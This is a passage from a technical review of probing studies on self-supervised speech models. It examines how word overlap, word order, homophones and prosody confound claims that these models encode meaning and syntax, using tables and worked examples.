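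Tseng and colleagues argue that meaning shapes these differences. They trained a linear map from GPT-2, a text model, to the spectrograms, and it worked better with the true pairing of text and sound than with a shuffled one. For 33 of the 35 pairs, this held even when they shuffled only among recordings of the same word.

Neighbouring words could also explain the result. The GPT-2 vectors also reflected the few words before the homophone. "Wait" often follows "to", "weight" often follows "of", and the end of one word can affect the start of the next. Tseng and colleagues compared spectrograms using a statistical model that included pauses, speaking rate and duration, but not the neighbouring sounds. They also do not describe splitting the data so that recordings from the same news programme could not appear in both the training and test sets, so the classifier might have learned something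 about particular speakers.

Whatever their cause, these differences are too small to explain the Speech2Vec vectors. If a classifier is right only 62.5 percent of the time, the two groups of sounds overlap heavily, and it is hard to see how an encoder working from such sounds could make "hail" and "hale" less alike than two random words. The differences matter more for probing studies. If a probe separates "wait" from "weight" with 60 percent accuracy, the model may have learned nothing beyond what is already in a spectrogram. The baseline should therefore be the accuracy of a probe on the spectrogram rather than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

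### French homophones and the words around them

A model that processes whole sentences can also use context to separate homophones. French is convenient for studying this because its spelling marks many plurals that speakers do not pronounce. *Livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same, and listeners tell them apart by the word before, such as *le* or *les*.

Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, took 1,000 examples of a homophone and its cue word from recordings of French sentences. They tested two large wav2vec 2.0 models fine-tuned to transcribe French and three sizes of Whisper, which uses an encoder to process the audio and a decoder to write the text. They kept only examples in which all five models had transcribed both words correctly.

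Probes were trained to predict singular or plural from the vectors for the homophone, and the same probes were run on networks with random weights. Accuracy jumped in the middle layers of the wav2vec 2.0 models, notably at layer 10, and rose more gradually in Whisper's encoders.

Whisper's decoders scored close to 100 percent, but in many cases decoders with random weights did too, so the high scores alone don't show that Whisper had learned grammar. The decoder works with written words, and *livre* and *livres* are spelled differently, which means the probe could succeed just by recognising the word.

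Mohebbi and colleagues then checked where the information came from. In one test, they set the cue word's contribution to a layer to zero and measured how much the vector for the homophone changed. In XLSR-53, one of the wav2vec 2.0 models, the effect was largest around layers 10, 12 and 15, close to where the probe's accuracy had jumped. In another test, they silenced the cue word in the recording. The wav2vec 2.0 models became much less confident in the correct spelling, but Whisper was barely affected unless they also removed the cue from the text its decoder had already generated.

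The wav2vec 2.0 models therefore use the cue word, which an ordinary probe cannot show. They carry information from this neighbouring word into the vector for *livres*, just as the vector for the *p* in "speak" can contain information about the *s*. They have not stored "plural" as part of the sound of *livres* itself.

That information may be fairly superficial. The common plural words *les*, *des*, *mes* and *ces* all end in the same vowel, while *le*, *la*, *un* and *mon* do not. A probe could tell plural nouns from singular ones by detecting this vowel just before the noun. It could also detect the *z* that French speakers pronounce between *les* and a noun that begins with a vowel, such as *enfants* ("children"). A stricter test would use only nouns that begin with a consonant. It would train the probe on nouns after *le* and *les*, then test it on nouns after *un* and *deux* ("two"),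 where a probe that had learned only the vowel would fail.

### Missing meaning or hidden meaning

Synonyms may have low similarity in speech models only because sound accounts for most of the distance between vectors, even if the models also encode meaning. Suppose each vector has one part for sound and another for meaning, and the squared distance is 100 times the squared difference in sound plus the squared difference in meaning. Let unrelated words differ by 1 in both parts, near homophones by 0.3 in sound and 1 in meaning, and synonyms by 1 in sound and 0 in meaning. The squared distance is then 101 between unrelated words, 10 between near homophones and 100 between synonyms, so synonyms are barely closer than unrelated words even though their meaning parts are identical.

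| Pair | Squared distance, whole vector | Squared distance, meaning part only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 + 1 = 101 | 1 |
| Synonyms | 100 + 0 = 100 | 0 |
| Near homophones | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1 |

In this imaginary model, synonyms are hardly closer than random pairs when distance is measured on the whole vector, even though the model represents meaning perfectly. A linear projection that removed the sound would reveal the meaning. Choi, Pasad and colleagues also distinguish the information a representation contains from the distances between representations. Raw distances still matter for tokens made by clustering, because clustering has no learned projection to correct them.

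The test pairs for a learned projection should contain only words absent from its training data, and the synonyms among them should not sound alike. The noun experiment by Orhan and colleagues came close to meeting these conditions. Its English models reached only low correlations, even though words shared between the training and test pairs may have helped. This makes it less likely that sound is masking a large amount of meaning, at least in a form that a linear projection can recover from isolated nouns.

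Sayeed and Aldarmaki obtained a stronger result by turning LibriSpeech recordings into sequences of HuBERT cluster numbers and training a new, deeper network to tell which words occur near each other. The distances between its word vectors had a correlation of 0.41 with those from a text model and 0.31 with edit distance. Words with vectors close to that of "eyes" included "arms", "hands" and "tears", but also "ice", which sounds similar.

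When the clusters were made from MFCCs instead, the correlation with the text model stayed around zero, so the HuBERT units clearly helped. But the new network learned from the contexts in which words occur, and could have acquired the meanings from them. HuBERT may have supplied only consistent labels for the sounds. One could test whether HuBERT had already learned some of the meaning by training the same network on phoneme transcriptions, which identify words only by sound. If the network did equally well, the result could be explained without assuming that HuBERT had learned anything about what the words mean.

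## Repeated words in intent recognition and sentence similarity

Speech models that place "big" and "large" far apart still do very well on some tests that seem to require understanding. A small classifier trained on a frozen speech model's representations can sort voice commands by intent with over 99 percent accuracy. Distances between the representations of whole spoken sentences also correlate with human judgements of meaning. Repeated words can raise both kinds of score, because recordings that share a word share its sound as well as its meaning.

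### Two collections of voice commands

*Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2019) introduced Fluent Speech Commands, a set of 30,043 recordings of 97 people giving commands such as "turn up the heat in the kitchen". Each recording has labels for the action, the object and the location. The labels form 31 combinations, called intents. For example, "turn on the lights", "switch the lights on" and "lights on" all have the same intent.

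The dataset contains only 248 different phrases. Lugosch and colleagues put different speakers in the training and test sets but kept every phrase in both, so a classifier can pass the test by recognising a phrase from training in a new voice.

The other common dataset, Snips SmartLights, comes from Saade, Coucke and colleagues (2018), in *Spoken Language Understanding on the Edge*. It has six intents, a vocabulary of about 400 words, and 1,660 sentences, all different. *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models* (2019) gives two examples: "Could you turn the lights on please?", with the intent SwitchLightOn, and "Turn the flat light to twelve", with the intent SetLightBrightness. Many words recur across the sentences, and a single word such as "on" can be a strong clue to the intent.

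### A baseline that uses only word identity

*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, the study that compared synonyms with near homophones, also tested how far word identity alone gets a classifier on these datasets. Choi, Pasad and colleagues turned each transcript into a bag of words, a vector that counts how often each vocabulary word occurs. With the coordinates in the order blue, sea, is, red, their two example phrases become

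- "blue sea is blue" = (2, 1, 1, 0)
- "red sea" = (0, 1, 0, 1)

These vectors leave out word order and any relation between words, so "sofa" is as far from "couch" as from "dog". The baseline is a decision tree trained on the vectors. It classifies a command through a series of checks, such as whether the command contains "off". The probe for the speech models is a single linear layer trained on their frozen representations.

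On Fluent Speech Commands, the decision tree reached 100 percent accuracy on the original test set and on a stricter one with new speakers. Across the two datasets, it nearly always beat or roughly matched the speech models. The study plots the speech models' scores without listing them.

The perfect score is unsurprising, since the tree can memorise which intent goes with each of the 248 phrases. The tree can also combine words in ways that a linear layer cannot, and it works from perfect transcripts, whereas the linear layer depends on whatever the speech model extracted from the sound. The result therefore shows that a classifier can get a perfect score on this test without any information about meaning, but not that speech models lack such information.

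Choi, Pasad and colleagues suggest that a speech model that beats the baseline must contain semantic information. But the model might instead be using word order, which the baseline discards, or the similar sound of "light" and "lights", which the baseline treats as unrelated words.

### New phrases made of old words

Arora, Ostapenko and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks*, divided Fluent Speech Commands so that some test sets contain only new speakers and others only new phrases. They tested the network from the original study, part of which had been pretrained on transcribed audiobooks to recognise phonemes and words. In the version shown here, they froze the pretrained part and trained only the layers that predict the intent.

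| Test set | Test speakers also in training | Test phrases also in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| New speakers | 0% | 100% | 92.9% |
| New phrases | 100% | 0% | 86.0% |
| New phrases, chosen for low overlap | 100% | 0% | 73.4% |

New phrases hurt accuracy more than new speakers did. The drop for new speakers probably comes from a more varied group of voices, since all the speakers in the original test set were native English speakers.

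Even the new phrases consist mostly of familiar words. By Arora and colleagues' measure, 98 percent of single words in the first new-phrase test set also occur in the training phrases, as do 91 percent in the harder set. For pairs of neighbouring words, the figures are 87 and 70 percent. A classifier that spots individual words could therefore still do fairly well.

In an earlier experiment, Lugosch and colleagues trained their model on only three phrases, "turn on the lights", "turn off the lights" and "switch on the lights", and then added "switch off the lights" to the test. Pretrained models were 97 percent accurate. But "off" alone separates the training phrases perfectly by intent, while "switch" does not, so a decision tree trained on bags of words would learn to rely on "off" and also get the new phrase right.

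A new word with a familiar meaning is harder. Lugosch and colleagues report that if their model is trained on "bedroom" and "washroom" but not "bathroom", it treats "bathroom" as "bedroom". They attribute this to the sound, and phoneme counts support that explanation. "Bathroom" is closer in meaning to "washroom" but closer in sound to "bedroom". Of its six phonemes, two differ from "bedroom" and three from "washroom", which gives normalised edit distances of 0.33 and 0.5.

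Knowledge of meaning helps somewhat on the new-phrase tests. When Arora and colleagues added word vectors from the text model fastText, accuracy rose from 86.0 to 88.3 percent on the new phrases and from 73.4 to 75.5 percent on the harder set. On the original test it rose only from 98.5 to 98.7 percent.

### Human ratings of spoken sentences

Sentence similarity tests check whether pairs of sentences that people rate as closer in meaning also have more similar vectors, so there are no intents to memorise. In *Semantic sentence similarity*, Merkx, Frank and Ernestus (2021) made spoken versions of a text collection called Semantic Textual Similarity (STS). Its 12,544 pairs come from sources such as headlines, forum posts and picture captions. Each pair's rating is the average of five people's scores, from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning).

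Merkx and colleagues generated all the sentences in six synthetic voices. They also had four people read a random 5 percent of the pairs, 638 in total. Pasad and colleagues used these natural recordings to compare ten speech models. In the basic version of their test, they averaged all the frames of a recording into one vector, and scored each pair of sentences A and B by

similarity(A, B) = average of cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) over all speakers i and j,

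where aᵢ is the vector for sentence A read by speaker i. Four readers for each sentence give 16 combinations. The model's final score is the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the human ratings.

Averaging makes the vector depend heavily on which words occur. Suppose, as a simplification, that every word lasts equally long and contributes its own vector, at right angles to all the others. The cosine between two sentences then depends only on the words they share. Take these two pairs:

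- "He turned down the music" and "He turned down the job"
- "The doctor is ill" and "A physician has fallen sick"

The first two sentences share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Each has five words, so their cosine is 4/5. The other two sentences share none of their nine words.

| Pair | Word overlap | Cosine | Similar in meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| music / job | 0.67 | 0.80 | no |
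| doctor / physician | 0 | 0 | yes |

A system that matches sounds would rank the first pair far above the second, even though "turned down" means "made quieter" in one of its sentences and "refused" in the other. In real recordings, the second pair would score above zero because different words share some sounds, but it would almost certainly still rank lower.

Such a system can still score well on a whole collection, because sentences about the same thing tend to use the same words. Two STS pairs in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), a thesis that extends the work of Pasad and colleagues, show where word overlap fails as a cue. The sentences "police arrested 2 honduran drug trafficking suspects" and "bulgarian police arrest head of drug trafficking group" share three of 12 different words, an overlap of 0.25, and have a similarity rating of only 1.4. A pair about Sarah Palin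 leaving Fox News shares four of 16 words, also an overlap of 0.25, but has a rating of 4.4. If a model ranks the second pair above the first, word overlap cannot explain why.

### What beats the word-overlap baseline

Merkx and colleagues tested networks that had learned to match photographs with spoken captions. The similarities between the networks' sentence vectors correlated with the human ratings, but more weakly for natural speech than synthetic speech. The researchers reported no word-overlap baseline, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from repeated words.

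Pasad and colleagues did include one, the fraction of words that two transcripts share. The table also includes results that *Bootstrapping meaning through listening* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) reports for the same natural recordings. That paper introduces WavEmbed, a network that compresses a recording into one vector and learns by reconstructing the sequence of HuBERT cluster numbers from that vector.

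| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| HuBERT, final layer averaged | 0.33 |
| Word overlap in the transcripts | 0.40 |
| WavEmbed, 100 clusters | 0.50 |
| VG-HuBERT, layer 11 | 0.64 |
| Text model (SimCSE) | 0.77 |

VG-HuBERT is HuBERT trained further on photographs with spoken captions. Its score of 0.64 comes from a special vector that the network computes for the whole recording. Averaging the frames of its eighth layer gave a slightly lower score. Pasad and colleagues conclude that speech models encode more than local acoustics and word identity.

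The result does show that the best models use more than exact word matches. Let o be the baseline's correlation with the human ratings (0.40), m the model's (0.64), and c the correlation between the model's similarities and the baseline's. The correlation that remains between model and ratings after controlling for word overlap is

partial correlation = (m − c·o) / √((1 − c²)(1 − o²)).

If c were 0.6, this would be 0.40/0.73, or about 0.55.

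But the word-overlap baseline is weak, and a better measure of shared sound might account for some of that remainder. In the police example, "arrested" and "arrest" count as different words, though they share most of their sounds. The baseline also gives "of" as much weight as "trafficking", whereas an average over frames gives more weight to long words, which tend to be more informative about the topic. A stronger baseline would compare phoneme sequences and weight each word by its duration.

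Pasad and colleagues also used an acoustic baseline, a spectrogram averaged over the sentence. The best models beat it by at least 50 percent, but it is easy to beat because averaging over several seconds destroys most of the information about which words occurred. The thesis reports that the researchers had stopped using networks with random weights before this experiment, so the sentence test has no untrained baseline.

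### Words and sentences in a visual-grounding model

In *From Sound to Sense* (October 2026), Pang tried to measure word recognition and sentence-level information separately. Given a spoken description such as "the chimney in the left", the model had to find the object in an aerial photograph and draw a box around it. The audio passed through a frozen Whisper model and then a small trainable adapter. All the speech was synthetic, in ten voices.

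Pang trained linear probes on 500 descriptions to identify the object, colour or position word that the speaker had used. The controls included chance, Whisper's own output and the output of an adapter with random weights.

| Word to identify | Chance | Whisper only | Random adapter | Trained to draw boxes | Also trained on language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object (20 options) | 5.0% | 55.5% | 50.0% | 31.0% | 66.0% |
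| Colour (9 options) | 12.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 34.1% | 31.7% |
| Position (8 options) | 20.0% | 64.2% | 58.9% | 39.1% | 74.8% |

The controls show that training the network to draw boxes made position words harder to decode. Pang concludes that the network inherited the information from Whisper. Without the controls, the score of 39.1 percent for position words would look like a result of that training, since chance is only 20 percent. The colour results are too uncertain to interpret, because so few test descriptions contained a colour word that one more correct answer would raise the score by at least two points.

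These controls are only partly untrained, because Whisper had already been trained on 680,000 hours of audio with text. They therefore cannot measure how much of Whisper's own score came from learning. That would require a Whisper network with random weights or a probe on a spectrogram.

Pang calls these probes semantic, but the label is always a word the speaker said, so a probe can find it by its sound. Another probe had to identify which of the 40 most common words occurred in a description. It scored about 88 percent, against a stated chance level of 15.8 percent, and four of the six trained networks scored exactly 88.1 percent. A short description contains only a few of the 40 words, so if the measure also counts words correctly marked absent, much of that score could come from marking most words absent.

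To test information about whole sentences, Pang took the vector for each recording and searched for the matching written description.

| Network | Correct text ranked first | Correct text in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to draw boxes | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Also trained to imitate a text model | 2.6% | 26.6% |

Chance for the top-ten column should be about 2 percent, not the 0.2 percent Pang gives for both columns, so the first network is at chance. A 0.2 percent chance of ranking the right text first implies about 500 texts, and ten places out of 500 is 2 percent.

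Pang concludes from this that only language supervision lets the network tell sentences apart. The test doesn't establish that, because the first network never learned to place its speech vectors near the matching text vectors. That network could contain plenty of information about the sentence in a form this search cannot use. The second network learned to imitate the text model, which is almost exactly what the search measures. And since the correct text is a transcript of the recording, a match requires only the right words. Searching for a paraphrase with different words would be a better test of meaning.

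Better word decoding did not necessarily help with the task either. The network with the highest object and position scores drew a correct box for 52.7 percent of descriptions, compared with 53.3 percent for the network trained only to draw boxes.

### Two kinds of overlap and their remedies

Words can repeat within a compared pair or between training and test data. The sentence similarity test has only the first kind of overlap, because it compares vectors directly and trains no probe. Having "police" in both sentences makes their vectors more similar. Fluent Speech Commands has only the second kind. Its classifier doesn't compare sentences, but every test phrase also appears in its training data. A trained probe that compares pairs can have both problems, as in the noun experiment with "dog" and "hunting dog".

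Removing word overlap between the training and test sets does not remove it within the test pairs. A researcher could train a probe on sentences about the police and test it on sentences about Cyprus, with no words in common between the two sets, and the two sentences in a test pair could still share many words.

The most direct way to control for word overlap within pairs is to compare pairs with equal overlap but different ratings, such as the police and Palin examples. A stricter test gives the model a sentence, a paraphrase with different words, and a distractor that repeats the original words but changes the meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this test for text and counts a failure when the distractor is closer to the original than the paraphrase is. Both pretrained and instruction-tuned models failed in this way. *Polysemanticity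 or Polysemy?* (2026) similarly found that, in nine text models, sharing a word form made the representations of single words more similar than sharing a meaning did. Some sensitivity to repeated words is therefore not specific to audio. In speech, the paraphrase and the distractor should also be matched for length, and the paraphrase should share few sounds with the original.

If there are too few matched pairs, researchers can estimate the effect of overlap statistically. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) does this for probes trained on one set of sentences and tested on another. Accuracy correlated with how similar the two sets were in length and vocabulary, but the main pattern remained after the researchers regressed out these similarities.

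The remedy for overlap between training and test data is to hold something out, and what to hold out depends on the claim being tested. Holding out phrases tests whether a classifier can handle familiar words in a new arrangement, while holding out words, such as "bathroom", tests whether it can connect a new sound to a known meaning. Pang chose an intermediate option, holding out combinations of attribute and object, because 277 of the 278 combinations in the standard test also occurred in training. The new split held out 17 combinations, so that "blue ship" and "red car" might occur in training but "blue car" only in the test. Two retrained networks scored about 12 points lower on the held-out combinations than on familiar ones.

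A bag-of-words baseline is useful for both tasks if it uses the same data split as the speech model. For sentence similarity, the baseline is the word-overlap score for each pair. For intent recognition, it is a classifier trained on the word counts of the commands. Taking the words from an automatic transcript would make the comparison with a speech model fairer, because recognition errors would then affect the baseline too.

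### Recognising a word in any voice

A model that only recognises words has still learned something. Two people saying "kitchen" can produce very different sounds, and the model has to ignore most of that variation while keeping the smaller differences that separate "kitchen" from "chicken".

Pasad and colleagues measured this ability on telephone conversations by testing whether two recordings contained the same word. They trained a small recurrent network on different inputs and scored it by average precision, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.84 with an ordinary spectrogram, 0.93 with wav2vec 2.0 and 0.98 with WavLM-Large. Pretraining clearly helped, although training the recurrent network on spectrograms alone already gave a fairly high score.

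The results are less favourable when vectors are compared directly by distance. Zhu and colleagues built a second similarity test from recordings by many speakers with different accents, and the correlation for averaged HuBERT vectors fell from 0.33 to between 0.02 and 0.04. Differences between voices seem the more likely cause, because they could have masked the words in the new test. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that HuBERT had benefited from similar voices in the STS recordings, but every STS score averages over the same 16 combinations of speakers, so voices should affect all pairs about equally. WavEmbed still reached about 0.6 on the new test, so the information was there, but it took further training to make it usable.

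This supports the claim that speech models learn to recognise words despite differences in voice, but not yet the claim that they learn meaning. A bag of words, which is equivalent to perfect word recognition, contains nothing that connects "bathroom" with "washroom".

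## Sentence structure and word order in English and Dutch speech models

A bag of words can be enough to recognise a voice command, but it does not record how the words fit together. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same bag of words. Several studies have used probes to look for sentence structure in speech models. The main confound in these studies is word order, because words that belong together grammatically are usually next to each other.

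### Dependency trees and the neighbour rule

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, except for one word at the top, usually the main verb. For "The old dog chased a cat", the tree is

```
chased
├── dog
│   ├── The
│   └── old
└── cat
    └── a
```

A sentence of six words always has five links. Now ignore grammar and simply link each word to the next one.

| Neighbour link | In the tree? |
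|---|---|
| The – old | no |
| old – dog | yes |
| dog – chased | yes |
| chased – a | no |
| a – cat | yes |

The neighbour rule recovers three of the five links, giving it an undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) of 60 percent. UUAS is a common measure for structural probes. To compute it for a model, researchers connect all the words using the links with the smallest total distance in the probe's projection, then calculate the percentage of those links that are in the true tree.

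The other common measure is the correlation between predicted and true distances, and word order also does well on it. In the example, "The" and "cat" are five words and three links apart. Over all 15 pairs of words, the two distances have a rank correlation of 0.70. Hewitt and Manning obtained 0.58 from the neighbour rule on newspaper text.

A network can supply this information without having learned any English. Its Transformer layers mix surrounding sound into each word's vector, so neighbouring words can end up with similar vectors in any language.

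### English syntax and the neighbour-order control

Orhan and colleagues trained a structural probe on the synthetic recordings of web sentences that they had used for vowels. Linguists had marked the sentences' dependency trees by hand. The rank correlation between the probe's predicted distances and the true distances between words in the trees reached 0.76 for the English wav2vec 2.0 model (94 million parameters), 0.81 for the text model Pythia (1.4 billion) and 0.82 for the text model Llama 2 (13 billion). The speech model was much closer to the text models here than it was on noun meanings.

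Because the control models also reached fairly high syntax scores (plotted but not listed as numbers), Orhan and colleagues compared each model's projected distances with a second target, a "linear tree" that links every word to its neighbours. The control models matched the linear tree and the true tree about equally well, whereas the English-trained models matched the true tree better. Orhan and colleagues conclude that models trained on English represent true syntax and that those trained on French, music or environmental sounds do not.

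The comparison shows that the English-trained models contain something useful beyond word order, but this could be the identity of individual words. In the example, a probe that learned only that "a" never links to the word before it would drop the link between "chased" and "a". The best remaining way to attach "a cat" to the rest of the sentence would then be the correct link between "chased" and "cat", which would raise the score from three correct links to four.

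Word identity has a large effect in text models. In Hewitt and Manning's experiments, a random network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors closed 60 percent of the gap between the neighbour rule and a trained layer. A similar baseline for speech would pass word vectors from the transcript through a random network. Orhan and colleagues do not report one, so it is unclear how much of the English model's advantage comes from recognising words.

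A stricter score would count only links that skip over at least one word. The example has two, and the neighbour rule finds neither. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) broke down the scores of five text models by the distance between linked words. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words and then levelled off. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the probe's training data, in which most links join adjacent words. In a sentence such as "The dog near the cats barked", the noun next to the verb can mislead the probe. Orhan and colleagues give only overall scores for speech, so the advantage they report over the neighbour rule could come mostly from short links.

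### Nine kinds of structure in Dutch

In the most thorough study of this kind, De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six models on the same 831 hours of Dutch speech, including conversations, interviews, news and audiobooks. They trained two wav2vec 2.0 models, two first-round HuBERT models and two second-round HuBERT models, which learned from clusters produced in the first round. The two models of each type started from different random weights, so the researchers could check whether a result depended on chance.

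They tested nine kinds of structure at each layer and at many points in training.

| Structure | Test material | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Surface acoustics | 1,850 phone recordings | match with MFCCs |
| Phones | 37 phones | clustering |
| Syllables | 100 syllables | clustering |
| Syllable types, such as consonant-vowel | 20 types | clustering |
| Word forms | 250 words | clustering |
| Word meaning | 120 words | match with fastText vectors |
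| Homophones | 2,326 triplets | ABX test |
| Part of speech | 200 words in 4 categories | clustering |
| Syntax | 2,406 sentences | UUAS |

For the clustering tests, they used the silhouette score to measure how well a trained projection separated new recordings. If a is an item's average distance to the others in its category and b is its average distance to the nearest other category,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

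A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and random structure gives a score around 0.

The baseline was the wav2vec 2.0 model that Orhan's group had trained on environmental sounds. It closely matches the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 models. The comparison with the HuBERT models is less controlled because they differ from the baseline in training objective as well as training audio.

### What each safeguard rules out

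All the test recordings come from one male audiobook reader whose recordings were not in the training data, so differences between voices can't create or blur clusters. However, the tests do not show whether a model recognises the same structure in another voice.

For part of speech, no word form occurs in both the training and the test data, so a probe cannot succeed by memorizing that a particular word is a noun. It could still use endings that many nouns share, or differences in length or stress between word classes such as nouns and adverbs. De Heer Kloots and colleagues applied a similar rule to syllable types, but not to syntax. Common words can recur in the syntax test sentences, so a probe can learn how a frequent word such as *de* ("the") usually attaches.

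The test of word meaning excludes same-word pairs and compares words only within a part of speech. Without the second restriction, a model that represented only part of speech could match the fastText distances, since fastText may also place nouns closer to other nouns than to verbs.

The homophone test uses three recordings with the same phonetic transcription. A and X are the same written word, B is a different one, and the model passes if A is closer to X than to B. Matching the transcriptions removes most of the acoustic confound, leaving only small differences in pronunciation, but it introduces a confound from context. The models process a whole stretch of audiobook, so a word's vector can include information from neighbouring words that identifies it, as *les* does for *livres* in French. Most of the Dutch pairs are also forms of one word, such as *brigade* and its plural *brigaden*,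 or the present and past of a verb, so the test measures number and tense more than word meaning.

### When the Dutch models pass the baseline

After 100,000 training steps, the Dutch models generally did better than the baseline on every linguistic structure. De Heer Kloots and colleagues followed one of the wav2vec 2.0 models in detail. Most of its linguistic scores passed the baseline at around 10,000 steps, about when its match with surface acoustics levelled off. Its part-of-speech score passed the baseline later, at around 25,000 steps, and its syntax score at around 50,000.

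The date for syntax is late partly because the baseline already gets many links right from word order without having learned Dutch, so a Dutch model has to learn quite a lot before it scores higher. But the researchers also measured when each score reached 95 percent of its own maximum, which does not depend on the baseline. By this measure, part of speech and syntax still came last in the wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT models. Syntax was also the only score that kept improving consistently when they extended training to 200,000 steps.

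There are at least two explanations for this order. A model may need to recognise words before it can learn how they combine, or it may be slow to learn to use context from beyond a single word. Tanibata and colleagues favour abstraction as the general principle, and found that it also fits the order in which models learn pitch and stress. It fits the Dutch results less well, because the scores for word meaning and homophones sometimes rose before those for word form. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest suppressing word-form information during training and checking whether syntax still develops.

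In the first-round HuBERT models, layer 6 did no better than the baseline on part of speech or syntax. The second-round models learned to predict clusters taken from that layer, yet their peak scores were higher than the first-round models' on every linguistic test. The clusters were apparently useful for learning syntax even though little syntax could be detected in them. A researcher who had probed only layer 6 of the first-round models might have concluded that they learned no syntax from training on Dutch.

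De Heer Kloots and colleagues also ran a word-order check. All the speech-trained models eventually matched the true trees better than they matched a chain linking neighbouring words, while the environmental-sound model matched the chain better. This agrees with the English result and extends it to natural recordings, a second language and HuBERT. As with the English result, the speech-trained models' advantage could come from information about how particular words usually attach.

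The "true" trees contain errors. They come from software that analysed the transcripts, and its documentation reports 88 percent accuracy on links. A model might therefore lose points for a correct link.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues acknowledge that slight differences in pronunciation may affect the homophone scores. They also did not test whether the results depended on training on Dutch in particular. Their only control model was trained on almost no speech, so training on another language might have produced some of the same results.

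### Sentence length and telltale words

Sentence length was a confound in earlier work, because longer sentences tend to have deeper syntax trees. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) averaged each model's vectors over a sentence and used linear regression to predict the depth of its tree. It compared the results with predictions from the number of words and from a bag of words. It also tested whether sentences with similar trees had similar vectors, after removing the words from the trees so that shared vocabulary could not count as shared structure.

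The middle layers of the speech models did best, and they predicted depth better than the bag of words once Shen and colleagues added the word count to the vectors. Adding the count is fair because averaging over time removes most information about sentence length, whereas the counts in a bag of words add up to it. But Shen and colleagues also concluded from the comparison that most of the syntactic information in speech models is mixed with information about word identity. The newer studies use more detailed probes but haven't ruled this out.

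Minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one word or ending so that only one is acceptable, avoid the length problem. *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, by He, Wang and colleagues, used 116,300 pairs in one synthetic voice, covering 67 grammatical tasks and four conceptual ones. Self-supervised models scored above 90 percent on syntax, 80 to 90 percent on word endings and around 60 percent on concepts.

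A pair controls for shared words only if the probe compares the two sentences. Here the probe labeled each sentence separately as acceptable or unacceptable. One pair contrasts "Even Suzanne has really joked around" with the same sentence using "ever" instead of "really". If "ever" marks the unacceptable sentence throughout that task, a probe can succeed by detecting the sound of that word. In the conceptual example, a kettle is used for boiling and a hammer is not. The word "hammer" is a poor clue if it also appears in acceptable sentences. Some of the gap between grammar and concepts could therefore come from how easily a single word reveals the label.

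Untrained networks support this concern. Many of them scored above chance on the syntactic tasks but stayed near chance on the conceptual ones. He and colleagues take this into account with a "selection score",

selection = trained accuracy × (1 + (0.5 − untrained accuracy) / 0.5),

which simplifies to 2 × trained accuracy × (1 − untrained accuracy). If a trained network scored 90 percent and an untrained one 65 percent, the result would be 0.63. The formula penalises tasks that an untrained network can do, but it doesn't measure the gain from training. If both networks scored 90 percent, training would have added nothing, and the selection score would still be 0.18.

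He and colleagues also replaced the vectors with random numbers, and accuracy fell to chance. They take this as evidence against leftover acoustic confounds, but the replacement removes information about the sentence's sound as well as its grammar. The test therefore shows only that the classifier needs some information from the recording. A bag-of-words classifier for each task would be a better control, because it would show which tasks can be solved from a single word.

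### Are pauses and intonation a confound?

Speakers also mark sentence structure with their voices. They tend to lengthen the last word of a phrase and may pause after it. Such features, along with pitch and loudness, are called prosody. In "When the dog barked, the cat ran", the neighbour rule wrongly links "barked" to "the". A pause between the two words is a clue that they aren't linked, so a probe that used pauses and word order could outperform the neighbour rule without identifying any words.

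In *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) measured how well such cues predict sentence structure. They trained networks to predict an English sentence's syntactic tree from its words, the pauses between them, or each word's duration per syllable. The table shows how much uncertainty about the tree remains in each case, so lower values mean better predictions. The values are in nats, a unit of information similar to bits.

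| Available cues | Conversations | Audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 48.2 |
| Pauses | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Word durations | 33.7 | 46.6 |
| Words | 5.25 | 12.8 |
| Words and pauses | 5.27 | 13.6 |
| Words and durations | 5.30 | 13.5 |

In conversations, durations removed about 9 percent of the uncertainty, and the words removed 86 percent. The largest effect, 10.2 percent, came when the network predicted only where phrases begin and end. In audiobooks, neither cue removed more than about 5 percent, whether the network predicted the full tree or only the phrase boundaries.

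Min and colleagues found no evidence that prosody adds information once the words are known. Their estimate of the uncertainty rises slightly when they add prosody, but the true uncertainty cannot, so the increase must come from imperfect networks. That error could hide a small contribution from prosody, and they did not test pitch or loudness.

These figures make it unlikely that pauses and durations explain most of a speech model's syntax score. The controls also suggest this. Networks trained on music or environmental sounds can presumably detect a silence, and a French-trained network has been exposed to pauses between phrases, yet none of these controls matched the true English trees better than neighbour order. Lengthening is harder to rule out, because a network can detect that "barked" is unusually long only if it has learned roughly how long the word normally is, which gives an English-trained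 model an advantage.

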